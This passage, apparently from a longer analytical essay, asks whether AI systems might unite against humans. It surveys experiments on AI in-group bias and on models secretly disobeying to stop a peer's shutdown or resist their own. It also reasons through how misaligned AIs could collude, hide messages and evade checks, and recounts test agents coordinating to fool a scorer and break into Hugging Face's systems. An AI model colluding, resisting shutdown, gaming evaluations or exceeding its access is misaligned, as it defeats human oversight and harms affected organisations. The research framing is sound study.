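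Cassel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory about what makes things go well or badly for someone. On the first, only good and bad experiences count, so a model that feels nothing has no welfare to protect. On the second, things go well for someone when they get what they want, so a model that feels nothing might still have interests if it really wants something.

Models express consistent preferences, but those preferences may not motivate them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as competitions in which a sponsor would supposedly fund a particular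 outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in some competitions and low in others.

The models' own rankings of the outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of their entries. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake, and those written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. The models were able to try harder, since simply urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also did worse when the sponsor was going to fund something generally harmful.

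The experiment falls well short of ruling out common interests among AI systems. A good human translator might do equally careful work whichever charity the client supported, and we wouldn't conclude that she had no preferences. None of the outcomes concerned the model's own survival or freedom, which are the interests that the uprising story depends on. The researchers also tested mostly smaller or cheaper models, and a more capable agent working for weeks towards one goal might behave differently.

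For safety purposes, we could call even a trained habit of avoiding shutdown an interest, and ask whether other models' habits tend toward the same outcomes. But a developer might be able to train the habit out of the next version, which no employer can do with a factory worker's need for food.

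## Experiments on how AI models treat other AIs

People often favour members of their own group even when they gain nothing by it. A football fan may stop to help a stranger wearing their team's scarf but walk past one wearing a rival's. AI systems might do something similar, so the third step in the argument for a united revolt, that AIs care about and side with one another, could be true even if their interests conflict.

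Researchers have tested how AI models treat other AIs by giving them chances to help, trust, reward or protect those AIs, and the models often did so. But a model that is kind to another AI may be kind to everyone, so evidence of loyalty among AIs requires a comparison, such as with how the same model treats a person in the same position.

### Help and comfort at work

Cassel and colleagues looked for signs of welfare regard, meaning concern for another being for its own sake. They put Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 into seven workplace situations with another AI.

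In one situation, the model manages a second AI that receives abusive comments on its code. The model can comfort the second AI or complain about the reviewer. In another, the model has filled the queue for a shared computer, and a newcomer can't start work unless the model gives up some of its own jobs. In a third, the model sees messages from a peer that is stuck on a difficult proof. In a fourth, a user asks the model to build an experiment that might distress the AI it tests, and the user doesn't hint that this could be a problem.

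Averaged over all the situations, Claude did something that counted as welfare regard 38% of the time, compared with 27–32% for the other models. The models differed widely in individual situations. Grok almost never comforted a subordinate or a struggling peer, but gave up more of its computer time than any other model. Gemini was the most likely to offer the struggling peer practical help, but showed almost no concern for the subjects of experiments. No model complained about the abusive reviewer in more than 10% of trials.

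Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subordinate in 43% of trials and a struggling peer in only 14%. This looks more like a manager's sense of duty than sympathy for fellow AIs, since both the subordinate and the peer were AIs. The AIs that needed help weren't always honest. A Gemini agent trying to get computer time sent a Kimi agent a fake system message telling it to cancel its jobs.

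Claude was the most protective of the subjects of experiments. When a user asked for training that would make a model's reports about its own welfare unreliable, Claude refused 98% of the time, while Kimi, the next most protective model, refused 28%. The models objected openly, and the researchers saw no secret sabotage of the experiments.

### Why the regard is only apparent

Cassel and colleagues claim only to have measured apparent welfare regard, because an action that benefits another AI can have many causes. A model may share computer time because it assumes that somebody wants both jobs finished. One that adds a way for the subject to leave a distressing experiment may be avoiding anything that resembles harm, whoever the subject is. Models may also be copying human office manners, or extending to AIs the helpfulness that developers train them to show people.

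The researchers didn't look inside the models for the causes of their behavior, and the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones. They also had to assume that what is good for people, such as kind words, is good for models too.

Some of Claude's behaviour is consistent with real concern for its peers. It helped a peer far more often when the peer expressed high distress, and less often when it had to give up more to help. When it monitored hostile conversations between agents, it always intervened if that left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and it intervened less often as that number rose.

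Claude's concern for experimental subjects also rose with the number of parameters they had. The rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the order of concern matched the order of size exactly. Before making a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that this "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Someone worried about suffering might treat small models worse if larger ones seemed more likely to be capable of suffering, whereas someone loyal to AIs as such would have little reason to do so.

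The same concern could also disappear with a change of instructions. When the researchers told Claude it was responsible for how all the agents got on, it shared computing capacity almost every time. When they told it that its aim was to clear its own backlog, it hardly shared at all. A company might therefore be able to make its agents more or less generous to each other by changing only a sentence or two of their instructions.

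All the recipients were AIs, so these results don't show whether the models would have done more for a person. Other experiments give some reason to think they would. Cassel and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues (2024) in which most models sent less money to AI players than to human ones in games of trust. They also cite a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) in which agents had to survive on scarce resources. Claude models mostly shared, but GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models in 50%.

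### Favouring the family name

Cassel and colleagues also told each model which family the other AI belonged to. Claude showed welfare regard towards other Claude models 48% of the time, and towards models from other families 36%. Gemini also favoured its own family, but Grok treated its own worse. The gap between the two rates was up to 13 percentage points across the five models.

Claude's favouritism appeared in five of the seven situations, but in one of those it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini's came mainly from two situations, the abused subordinate and the struggling peer.

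The researchers then gave some of the recipients false names. In a test about sharing resources with a coworker, Claude shared 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with a real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Once the researchers took the label into account, the recipient's actual model made no significant difference to how often Claude shared.

Claude seldom explained its choices this way. It usually said it was maximising efficiency when it shared with a supposed Claude, and that it had to focus on its own task when it refused a supposed GPT. Claude may find another Claude's reasoning easier to predict, which could be a good reason to trust its own family more. But it didn't give this reason in its visible answers, and it rated the abilities of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 about equally.

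AI models' favouritism towards their own model family makes a general alliance of AIs less likely, because a Claude model that puts Claude first puts Gemini, Grok and GPT second. Cassel and colleagues also cite research by Betley and colleagues (2026) in which Claude models favoured Anthropic, the company that owns them. This differs from workers' class loyalty, which doesn't usually extend to their employer.

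The bias could still be dangerous on a small scale if a Claude monitor judged another Claude model too leniently. Since the label seems to cause the bias, hiding the monitored model's name might remove much of it.

### Trusting a wrong majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing other participants, who were secretly working with him, all give the same wrong answer. People gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. In a later experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990), conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the others belonged to the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when they belonged to an opposing one.

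Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted the design for 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The nine tasks ranged from comparing lines to science questions and logic puzzles. Before answering, each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched from the answer it had given alone to the wrong one.

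When the participants had no group labels, models conformed to the wrong majority 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told the models about two groups and varied which one the majority came from.

| The two groups | Conformity to own group | Conformity to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

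The first row could be taken as evidence of loyalty among AIs. Models followed a wrong majority more often when it consisted of AIs, and the increase was statistically significant. This is a form of in-group favouritism, treating others better or trusting them more because they are labelled as members of one's own group.

The colour groups were arbitrary, yet belonging to Group Blue raised conformity almost as much as being an AI did. The gap between the two colour groups was about 12 points, compared with less than 6 between AIs and humans. If models had a special loyalty to AIs, the distinction between AIs and humans should have mattered most, but it mattered least of the three, mainly because models didn't significantly discount human majorities.

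Soffer and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Developers train models to defer to people, which might cancel out any distrust of humans as outsiders. Alternatively, a model may already assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human, so labelling them as human would change little. Both explanations are compatible with some extra trust in AIs. However, several of the tasks were exam-style questions that language models are good at, so this trust could reflect a reasonable expectation that AIs would answer well rather than loyalty to them.

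The result for model families was less certain. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to models from their own family, but the average increase was statistically significant only when one small Llama model was excluded.

When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%. Being an AI and belonging to a family no longer had significant effects, but colour still had a small one, with 8.0% conformity to the model's own colour and 4.8% to the other. An agent that plans over many steps may therefore be less prone to this bias than one that answers immediately, though companies still use quick, cheap models for many jobs.

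Soffer and colleagues also tried labels that signalled trustworthiness. When they described the members of the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" and said nothing about the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6%, higher than for any of the three kinds of group. A model so easily swayed by a flattering label doesn't seem strongly attached to its own kind. Agreeing with a wrong answer is also very different from solidarity, because it requires no sacrifice from the model and doesn't help the AIs that gave the answer.

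### Sharing points with humans and agents

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested favouritism when other participants stood to gain. They adapted a classic experiment in which psychologists divide people into meaningless groups and ask them to share out rewards. People tend to favour their own group even in such groups.

The researchers divided 64 AI agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to split points between two recipients. The options ranged from strongly favouring the first recipient to favouring the second, with roughly fair splits in the middle.

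When all the participants were AIs, the agents gave more to members of their own group than to members of the other group. They did this under three payoff schemes, which varied how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose fairer splits.

When the researchers then told the agents that the other group was all human, the favouritism disappeared. The splits moved back towards the middle and no longer differed significantly from those within a group. If AI agents saw themselves as a class opposed to humans, their bias should have been strongest here. Instead, they showed bias only when the other group was made up of AIs.

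Wang and colleagues think the bias comes from the human writing that models learn from, while the fairness comes from a separate norm about how to treat humans. They warn that this norm is fragile, since the favouritism can return when an agent doubts that the others are human. People could suffer as a result, so the paper's title is a reasonable warning. But an agent that treats a person unfairly because it mistakes them for another AI isn't showing loyalty to AIs.

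### Protecting a peer from shutdown

The experiments that look most like the start of an uprising are about peer-preservation, in which a model acts, without being asked, to keep another model from being shut down. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses published the main study in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported its findings for Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*.

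The researchers gave models routine work at a fictional company. If a model did the work properly, the company would shut down another AI, its peer. Nobody told the model to prevent the shutdown. The model read documents that showed how well the two had worked together and included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

Kahn lists seven models in the study, though later accounts mention eight: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All seven sometimes acted against their instructions in ways that would keep the peer running. Gemini 3 Flash did so for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials in one kind of test, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 97% of trials in another. These rates were the highest in the study and aren't typical of its results.

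Models protected trusted peers significantly more often than peers they had a bad working history with, but all seven models gave even those peers some protection. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly instead of disobeying in secret. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a separate team's replication of parts of the study with five of the models. In most of the tests, models again did more for peers with a better record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed by more than 20 points, and the original researchers also got different results when they tested it again, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure, which Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other If Threatened, Study Finds* also quoted, comes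 from Gemini 3 Flash, the model whose results were hardest to reproduce.

The replication also added a human comparison, which the original experiments lacked. The team tested four models in the same situation but replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire. The models broke the rules about as often for the human as for the AI, with no significant difference, though with about 50 trials per condition the team could have missed a modest one. Losing a job is arguably a smaller harm than being shut down for good, so similar rates of rule-breaking might even mean that the models gave more weight to the human.

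Some models do not protect their peers. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang presented GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 with similar decisions. The models fell into three types: those that overrode the shutdown, those that openly refused to take part, and those that fully complied.

In Yang's experiment, merely mentioning a peer also made some models much more likely to resist their own shutdown, which solidarity doesn't obviously predict. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Kahn reports a similar rise for Gemini 3 Pro, from 1% to 31%. In the Potter study, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". This might be concern for the peer, a convenient excuse, or a sign that a story about two companions makes a model behave more dramatically.

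### Why models protect their peers

According to Kahn, Song said her team didn't know why the models behaved as they did. The study suggests several possible causes, and whom a model would protect depends on which one is right.

Models may be imitating human loyalty. People often cover for colleagues they like, usually out of personal loyalty rather than loyalty to a class, and human writing is full of examples. This would explain why models did more for peers with a good record, and why they treated a human employee much as they treated an AI.

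Another possible explanation is that developers train models not to hurt people, and models apply that lesson too widely, treating the shutdown of an AI as hurting someone. This fits Claude Haiku's open refusals and the protection of bad peers. It doesn't easily explain why good peers got more protection, because deletion does the same thing to both.

Models could also be role-playing. A doomed colleague at a fictional company is a familiar plot, and a model that predicts how such a story goes might play the loyal friend. But the researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often behaved the same way in software that companies use to build agents, although the situation was still invented. Song also said that the instructions didn't stress the importance of finishing the task. Google DeepMind researchers had traced much of the earlier evidence of self-preservation to instructions that did.

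The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether they really wanted to save their peers or were playing a character with a difficult choice. In the replication, 99% of Kimi K2.5's rule-breaking transcripts showed that it had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead, but a model would do this in either case. The damage to a company that had given the model access to its computers could also be the same.

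If AIs felt solidarity with each other, a model would be expected to do more for an AI than for a human with the same record. The replication found no sign of this. Its results are compatible with the weaker claim that models care about AIs as much as they care about people, but a model that cared equally about both could side with people in a conflict as easily as with AIs.

These causes could also work together, and better comparisons would help separate them. Researchers could replace the peer with something without a mind that people would hate to lose, such as the only copy of a village's old photographs. If a model broke the rules as often to save the photographs as to save a peer, the cause would probably be a general reluctance to destroy valuable things. None of the peer-preservation experiments described here included such a test.

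It isn't clear whether more capable models will protect their peers more or less. In *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally did so less than smaller ones, though the decline wasn't steady. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

### A taste for machine-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports an experiment in which models favoured the work of AIs in general over that of people. Laurito and colleagues collected descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, with one description of each item by a person and others by five language models. The same five models then acted as shoppers or readers and chose between an item with a human-written description and the same item with a machine-written one.

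Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recomputed the results from the published data, which cover 21,828 valid choices. Models picked the machine-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people picked them 36% of the time.

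Żatuchin also tested whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and those by other models 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a difference of about 3.4 points or more, but could have missed a smaller one.

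Models from different companies preferred one another's text to human text, and didn't noticeably favour their own. This preference differs from class loyalty in that the AI that wrote the text gained nothing when a model chose it. If a shopping agent picks a blender because a model described it well, the shop benefits. A person who writes her own job application might lose to someone who had an AI write his, but that conflict is between two people.

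A shared preference for predictable text is enough to explain the result, without any attachment to whoever wrote it. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to text that was easy for them to predict, regardless of who had written it.

Familiarity may also explain part of self-preference, a model's tendency to give its own answers higher marks. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own writing, though later work found no consistent ability to do this across ten models. Chen and colleagues found that self-preference fell by a third to a half when they rewrote both answers in the same style.

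Żatuchin also re-analysed a study by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answered questions with the help of background passages. Models favoured passages they had written themselves by about 15 points, but the effect was nearly as large for passages by another model in the same family. A passage that a model wrote also tends to repeat the answer the model would give without it, so the preference may reflect that agreement more than favouritism towards its own writing.

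### Cooperating with a lookalike

Models may also treat an AI well because it resembles them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

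The researchers told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and ran each version 10 times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time, which is some evidence against the idea that AIs naturally look after each other.

Similarity changed the behaviour of most models. Six always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% but never at the highest scores, which would be unlikely if it cared for its own kind, since those scores meant the other player was most like itself.

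The models' written reasoning suggests why they cooperated. All of them gave a lot of weight to their own score, and they rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players. As the similarity between the players rose, more of the models argued that two similar players would probably make the same choice.

With the payoffs above, a player who sees an 80% chance that the other will choose the same way can expect 2.4 points from cooperating (0.8 × 3) and 1.8 from defecting (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5). If the chance is only 60%, defecting again has the higher expected score. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. A player who reasons this way is using similarity to predict the other's move, and could do the same with someone it disliked.

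Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were only random noise, and some models cooperated when told that a score existed but wasn't available. Kundu and colleagues mention related work by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), in which models cooperated when they expected the other player to reason as they did, whether or not it was the same model.

### Which AIs the models favoured

A united revolt would require models to favour AIs in general over humans, for the sake of those AIs. Favouring their own model family, or anyone with the right label, would more likely split AIs into rival groups. The table compares what each kind of experiment found.

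| Experiment | All AIs over humans? | Own family over other AIs? | Any labelled in-group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help and comfort at work | Not tested | Yes for Claude and Gemini; the reverse for Grok | In a test with Claude, the label mattered and the real model didn't |
| Following a wrong majority | Slightly, but not after step-by-step reasoning | Mostly through distrust of another family | Yes, with the largest gap between meaningless colours |
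| Sharing points | No; the bias vanished when the other group was human | Not tested | Yes, when all participants were AIs |
| Protecting a peer from shutdown | No significant difference between an AI and a human employee | Unclear | Unclear; a good working relationship increased protection |
| Choosing between texts | Yes, but the AIs that wrote them gained nothing | No detectable preference for a model's own text | Not tested |
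| Prisoner's dilemma | Not tested | Not tested separately from similarity | Most models cooperated with players described as very similar |

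## Cooperation without solidarity

Rival supermarkets can agree to overcharge for milk without liking each other. Each wants the extra profit, and any of them would take the others' customers if it could. AI systems might act together against people in much the same way, even though experiments have found little sign that models favour AIs in general. An AI could have a reason to join in even without the common interests and mutual care that the argument for a united revolt relies on.

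### Four ways of acting together

The usual uprising story assumes solidarity, with machines that share a grievance and risk themselves for each other. A group like this can survive defeats because its members accept losses for one another.

Members of an alliance cooperate for their own ends and leave when cooperating no longer serves them. The rebel Cylons and the surviving humans of *Battlestar Galactica* work together because they have the same enemy. An ally doesn't have to care about its partner, but it has to expect the partner to do what it agreed to do.

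Machines can also act together without a bargain or fellow feeling if they all obey one commander, as the terminators obey Skynet. A real equivalent would be thousands of AI instances that obeyed every order from one AI.

Finally, copies of a model might all see themselves as a single self. A copy that gave up its own task to help another would then lose nothing it cared about. Agent Smith and his copies in the *Matrix* sequels come close to this.

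A thousand machines attacking the same building could be allies, machines obeying one controller, or copies that think of themselves as one being. These could look the same from the outside, but their cooperation would break down in different ways. Allies may change sides for a better offer, while obedient machines change sides when somebody else takes control of them. Copies may help each other without limit but do nothing for a different model. Solidarity among AIs as a class would have to extend to strangers, so that a Claude model would accept a loss to help a Gemini model it had never dealt with.

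### Why AIs with different goals might ally

Prover, the university's AI, wants a theorem proved, and Trader, the investment firm's AI, wants its fund to grow. They compete for computing power in the same data centre, and neither cares about the other's goal. But people control the data centre and use much of it for other things. If Prover and Trader seized it and took half each, both could end up with more computing power than they have now.

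This possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes to control powerful AIs by setting them against each other. The plan is to reward each AI for exposing the others, and it assumes that AIs whose goals conflict with ours will also have goals that conflict with each other's. But the AIs might recognise the plan and realise that they would all gain more if none of them informed on the others.

Two AIs that reasoned alike might manage to cooperate under close supervision. Each could predict the other's choice by thinking through its own, as many models seemed to do in the prisoner's dilemma when researchers told them the other player was very similar. The AIs could then both keep quiet about a plot without exchanging a message. People would find it hard to join such an arrangement because they couldn't predict the AIs' choices nearly as well. The AIs might also hide messages in text that looks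 ordinary to people.

Making sure that everyone kept the bargain after winning would be harder. One suggestion is that advanced AIs could inspect each other's code to check that their promises were sincere. Another is that they could jointly build a new AI whose goals combined theirs, then hand over everything they had taken to it. Once this successor was running and dividing its effort between Prover's theorem and Trader's fund, neither AI would need to trust the other.

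The general pattern is familiar, though parts of this sound far-fetched. Rival colonial powers often negotiated over land without asking the people who lived there. Regular contact gave the powers many chances to settle their quarrels, usually in ways that harmed the inhabitants. If AIs could exchange thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read one, they might leave people out of their deals even if they felt no hatred.

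People could lose even to AIs that had never agreed on anything. Although the Spanish conquerors of Peru fought a civil war over the city of Cuzco in the 1530s, while the Inca were still resisting them, Spain kept Peru.

### Why an alliance might fail

The supermarkets' agreement is fragile because no court will enforce it. Each supermarket is tempted to cut its prices secretly, and competition authorities often give companies another reason to break the agreement by offering immunity to the first one that confesses.

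An alliance of AIs would have the same weakness, with much more at stake. Once Prover and Trader had beaten the humans, Trader could use its half of the computing power to go after Prover's half. Prover could rely on Trader's promise only while it could punish Trader for breaking it. Building a joint successor wouldn't solve the problem, since each AI could try to tamper with the design to favour its own goal.

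AIs with different owners would also find it hard to check each other's intentions. The university and the investment firm would presumably keep their models' weights private. Even if Trader obtained a copy of Prover's weights, it would need a reliable method for reading intentions from a vast list of numbers. If such a method existed, the owners could use it on their own AIs first. Private messages would be risky too, because an investigator could pose as a discontented AI and ask to hear the plan. These obstacles would be much smaller for two AIs with the same owner, or for AIs that had become far better than people at understanding one another.

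Some AIs might also do better by siding with people. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* recommends promising large rewards to misaligned AIs that cooperate, though it deliberately argues its case strongly to provoke disagreement. People would pay most of the reward later, once they knew how to align AIs and were rich enough that a huge payment would cost them little. An AI that admitted to being misaligned would also immediately get something safe to give, such as time to run in a secure environment.

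An AI of roughly human ability might be unable to seize power itself but able to help more advanced AIs do so later. According to the proposal, such an AI would have better reasons to trust people than to trust its successors. It could read people's promises and see whether people kept the early ones. It would know almost nothing about the future AIs, which would have made no promise and might not care about keeping one.

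People could break their promises too, especially if a misaligned AI wanted its reward spent on something they found pointless. The proposal includes setting money aside in advance, putting the commitments in writing where AIs will see them, and paying some past AIs early to establish a track record. It also includes training each generation of AIs so that, if it turns out misaligned, its goals differ from those of the generation before. An AI that expected its successors to want something else would have less reason to help them win.

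The proposal includes the caveat that its case is much weaker for AIs above human level that could take over by working together. An alliance would be an obvious choice for these AIs, because they might communicate secretly, understand how each other makes decisions and find ways to prove that a promise was binding.

People and a misaligned AI might even bid against each other for a second AI's help. But people would have no reason to offer more than the help was worth to them. According to the proposal, if the help raised their chance of keeping control by 1%, they would never offer more than 1% of the future for it.

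### A small example

Suppose that Trader asks Prover to join a takeover. We can measure what each would get as a fraction of the world's computing power, and assume for now that Prover values every extra bit equally. Prover has to consider four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the takeover succeeds
- *q*, the chance that Trader then keeps the bargain
- *s*, the share that Trader has promised Prover
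- *c*, what Prover can expect if it stays with people, allowing for the chance that they break their promises

If the takeover fails or Trader cheats, Prover gets nothing. A Prover that cares only about its own goal will therefore join if *p* × *q* × *s* is greater than *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.4, *s* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 to Prover, which is less than the 0.1 it can expect from people. So Prover stays, even though Trader has promised it 0.4, four times as much.

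Prover could still decide to join if it cared enough about Trader. Suppose that Prover's help would raise Trader's expected share by 0.1, and that Prover values a gain for Trader at *w* times an equal gain for itself. It then joins if 0.08 + 0.1*w* is greater than 0.1, that is, if *w* is above 0.2.

| Situation | Value of joining | Value of staying | Weight on Trader's gain needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
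| Starting numbers | 0.08 | 0.10 | Above 0.2 |
| People offer twice as much | 0.08 | 0.20 | Above 1.2 |
| *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.10 | None |
| Both changes | 0.12 | 0.20 | Above 0.8 |

When people double their offer, Prover has to care more about Trader's goal than its own before it will join, but when Trader becomes more trustworthy, Prover joins even if it doesn't care about Trader at all. So an experiment that found no loyalty between two models couldn't rule out an alliance. It would also help to know whether the models could make believable promises to each other.

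The assumption that Prover always wants more computing power matters a lot. Suppose it could find its proof with a tenth of the world's computers and had no use for the rest. If people reliably offered it that tenth, staying would give it everything it wanted. Joining the takeover would give it only a 20% chance of getting it, because the takeover would have to succeed and Trader would have to keep its word. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* similarly argues that AIs with limited wants would have little to gain from a takeover if people paid them well.

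### When everyone waits for someone else

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act even when all their members want the same outcome. If a union wins higher wages for a whole factory, workers who never paid their dues get the rise too, so each worker may prefer to let the others pay.

Suppose that 100 AIs would each gain 0.2 from a law against arbitrary deletion. Each AI that campaigns raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point but loses 0.01, perhaps because its owner disapproves. If they all campaign, the law passes and each is 0.19 better off. But an AI's own campaigning brings it an expected gain of only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which is less than the 0.01 it loses. If each AI considers only its own gain, none of them campaigns.

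Olson thought small groups were more likely to cooperate, because each member could see that its contribution made a difference. Large groups, he thought, usually had to reward members who helped or punish those who didn't. His argument makes a plot between two powerful systems, like Colossus and Guardian, more plausible than an uprising of every AI on Earth.

However, concern for other AIs that was too weak to affect Prover's decision about Trader could still lead a large group to campaign. Each AI that campaigns also gives the other 99 a combined expected gain of 0.198, so an AI would find campaigning worthwhile if it gave their gains a little over 4% of the weight it gave its own.

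Copies of one model might not need even that. If all 100 AIs expected to make the same decision, each could treat its own choice as a choice for all of them and compare a gain of 0.19 with no gain.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include their written reasoning, to reconstruct how they cooperated.

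OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AIs can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and use one particular weakness to retrieve a piece of data from a target program. The test's designers estimate that the data can't be retrieved that way from about 30–40% of the target programs, which they hadn't intended.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave notes in a system that all the agents used to download software, and it asked for help there. Other agents soon found its notes. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

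Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required data for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would examine their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so they could have passed by handing in the data. Instead they spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face as part of this effort.

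An early account in Fortune (2026) said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR found that they were more interested in learning how the scorer worked. It had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason for each:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
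| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong. Still, the list includes neither resentment of people nor a wish for freedom.

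### What held the agents together

An alliance explains much of this. Most of the agents had the same problem, and a general way to fool the scorer would have solved it for all of them. They had a common interest in the strict sense, but it came from the test and not from their being AIs.

METR found very few trades between agents and noticed no free-riding. Agents usually gave their discoveries away, often with no clear benefit to their own tasks. We would instead expect allies to bargain, and Olson's argument predicts that many would let others do the work.

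Some agents went further and risked failing their tasks to get information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who were running out of time, then pressed them to agree. Many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the forbidden data. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If this was true, the agent had little to lose, although it still had a great deal of working time left.

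Other cases look more like solidarity. Several agents set up scripts that would report on the scorer after they had finished and could no longer benefit. One agent described this as altruistic in its reasoning. As far as their behaviour can show, these agents accepted a risk to help others in their group. But the group consisted of the agents on the message board, nearly all of whom were taking the same test. There is no evidence in their conduct that they would have done the same for an AI outside the group, such as a customer-service chatbot.

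Some agents also followed orders. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Another agent, asked to risk its own task, reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

No single agent was in command, though. The most active early coordinator played a fairly small part in the Hugging Face attack and seemed to lose interest when its idea led nowhere, while others carried on without it. Agents could also overrule each other, which Skynet's terminators cannot do. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for private data, another vetoed the idea as a form of manipulation, and the first agent dropped it.

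The possibility that the agents saw themselves as one being is harder to dismiss. About 95% were instances of a single internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. They often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, which METR thinks may be because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time. Cassel and colleagues suggest that such agents may identify with the whole swarm, which would explain why they were willing to give up points.

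Yet the agents kept separate names and sometimes quarreled over shared files. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted digital signatures so that others could tell who had sent a message. One agent considered that an impostor might be malicious. The agent that invented the scorer-reporting script eventually deleted its own copy because it didn't want to risk its task for so little information. If it had seen the whole swarm as itself, it would have had less reason to put its own score first.

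The agents seem to have been something like a large team, most of them copies, who started with a shared problem and had a strong habit of helping teammates. Training may have produced this habit. OpenAI reports that it trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training took place while other agents were using an earlier unauthorised message board. A model could learn from this to help whoever it met on such a board, without any loyalty to AIs as such. Researchers could test this by putting a human with the same problem on the board and seeing whether the agents helped.

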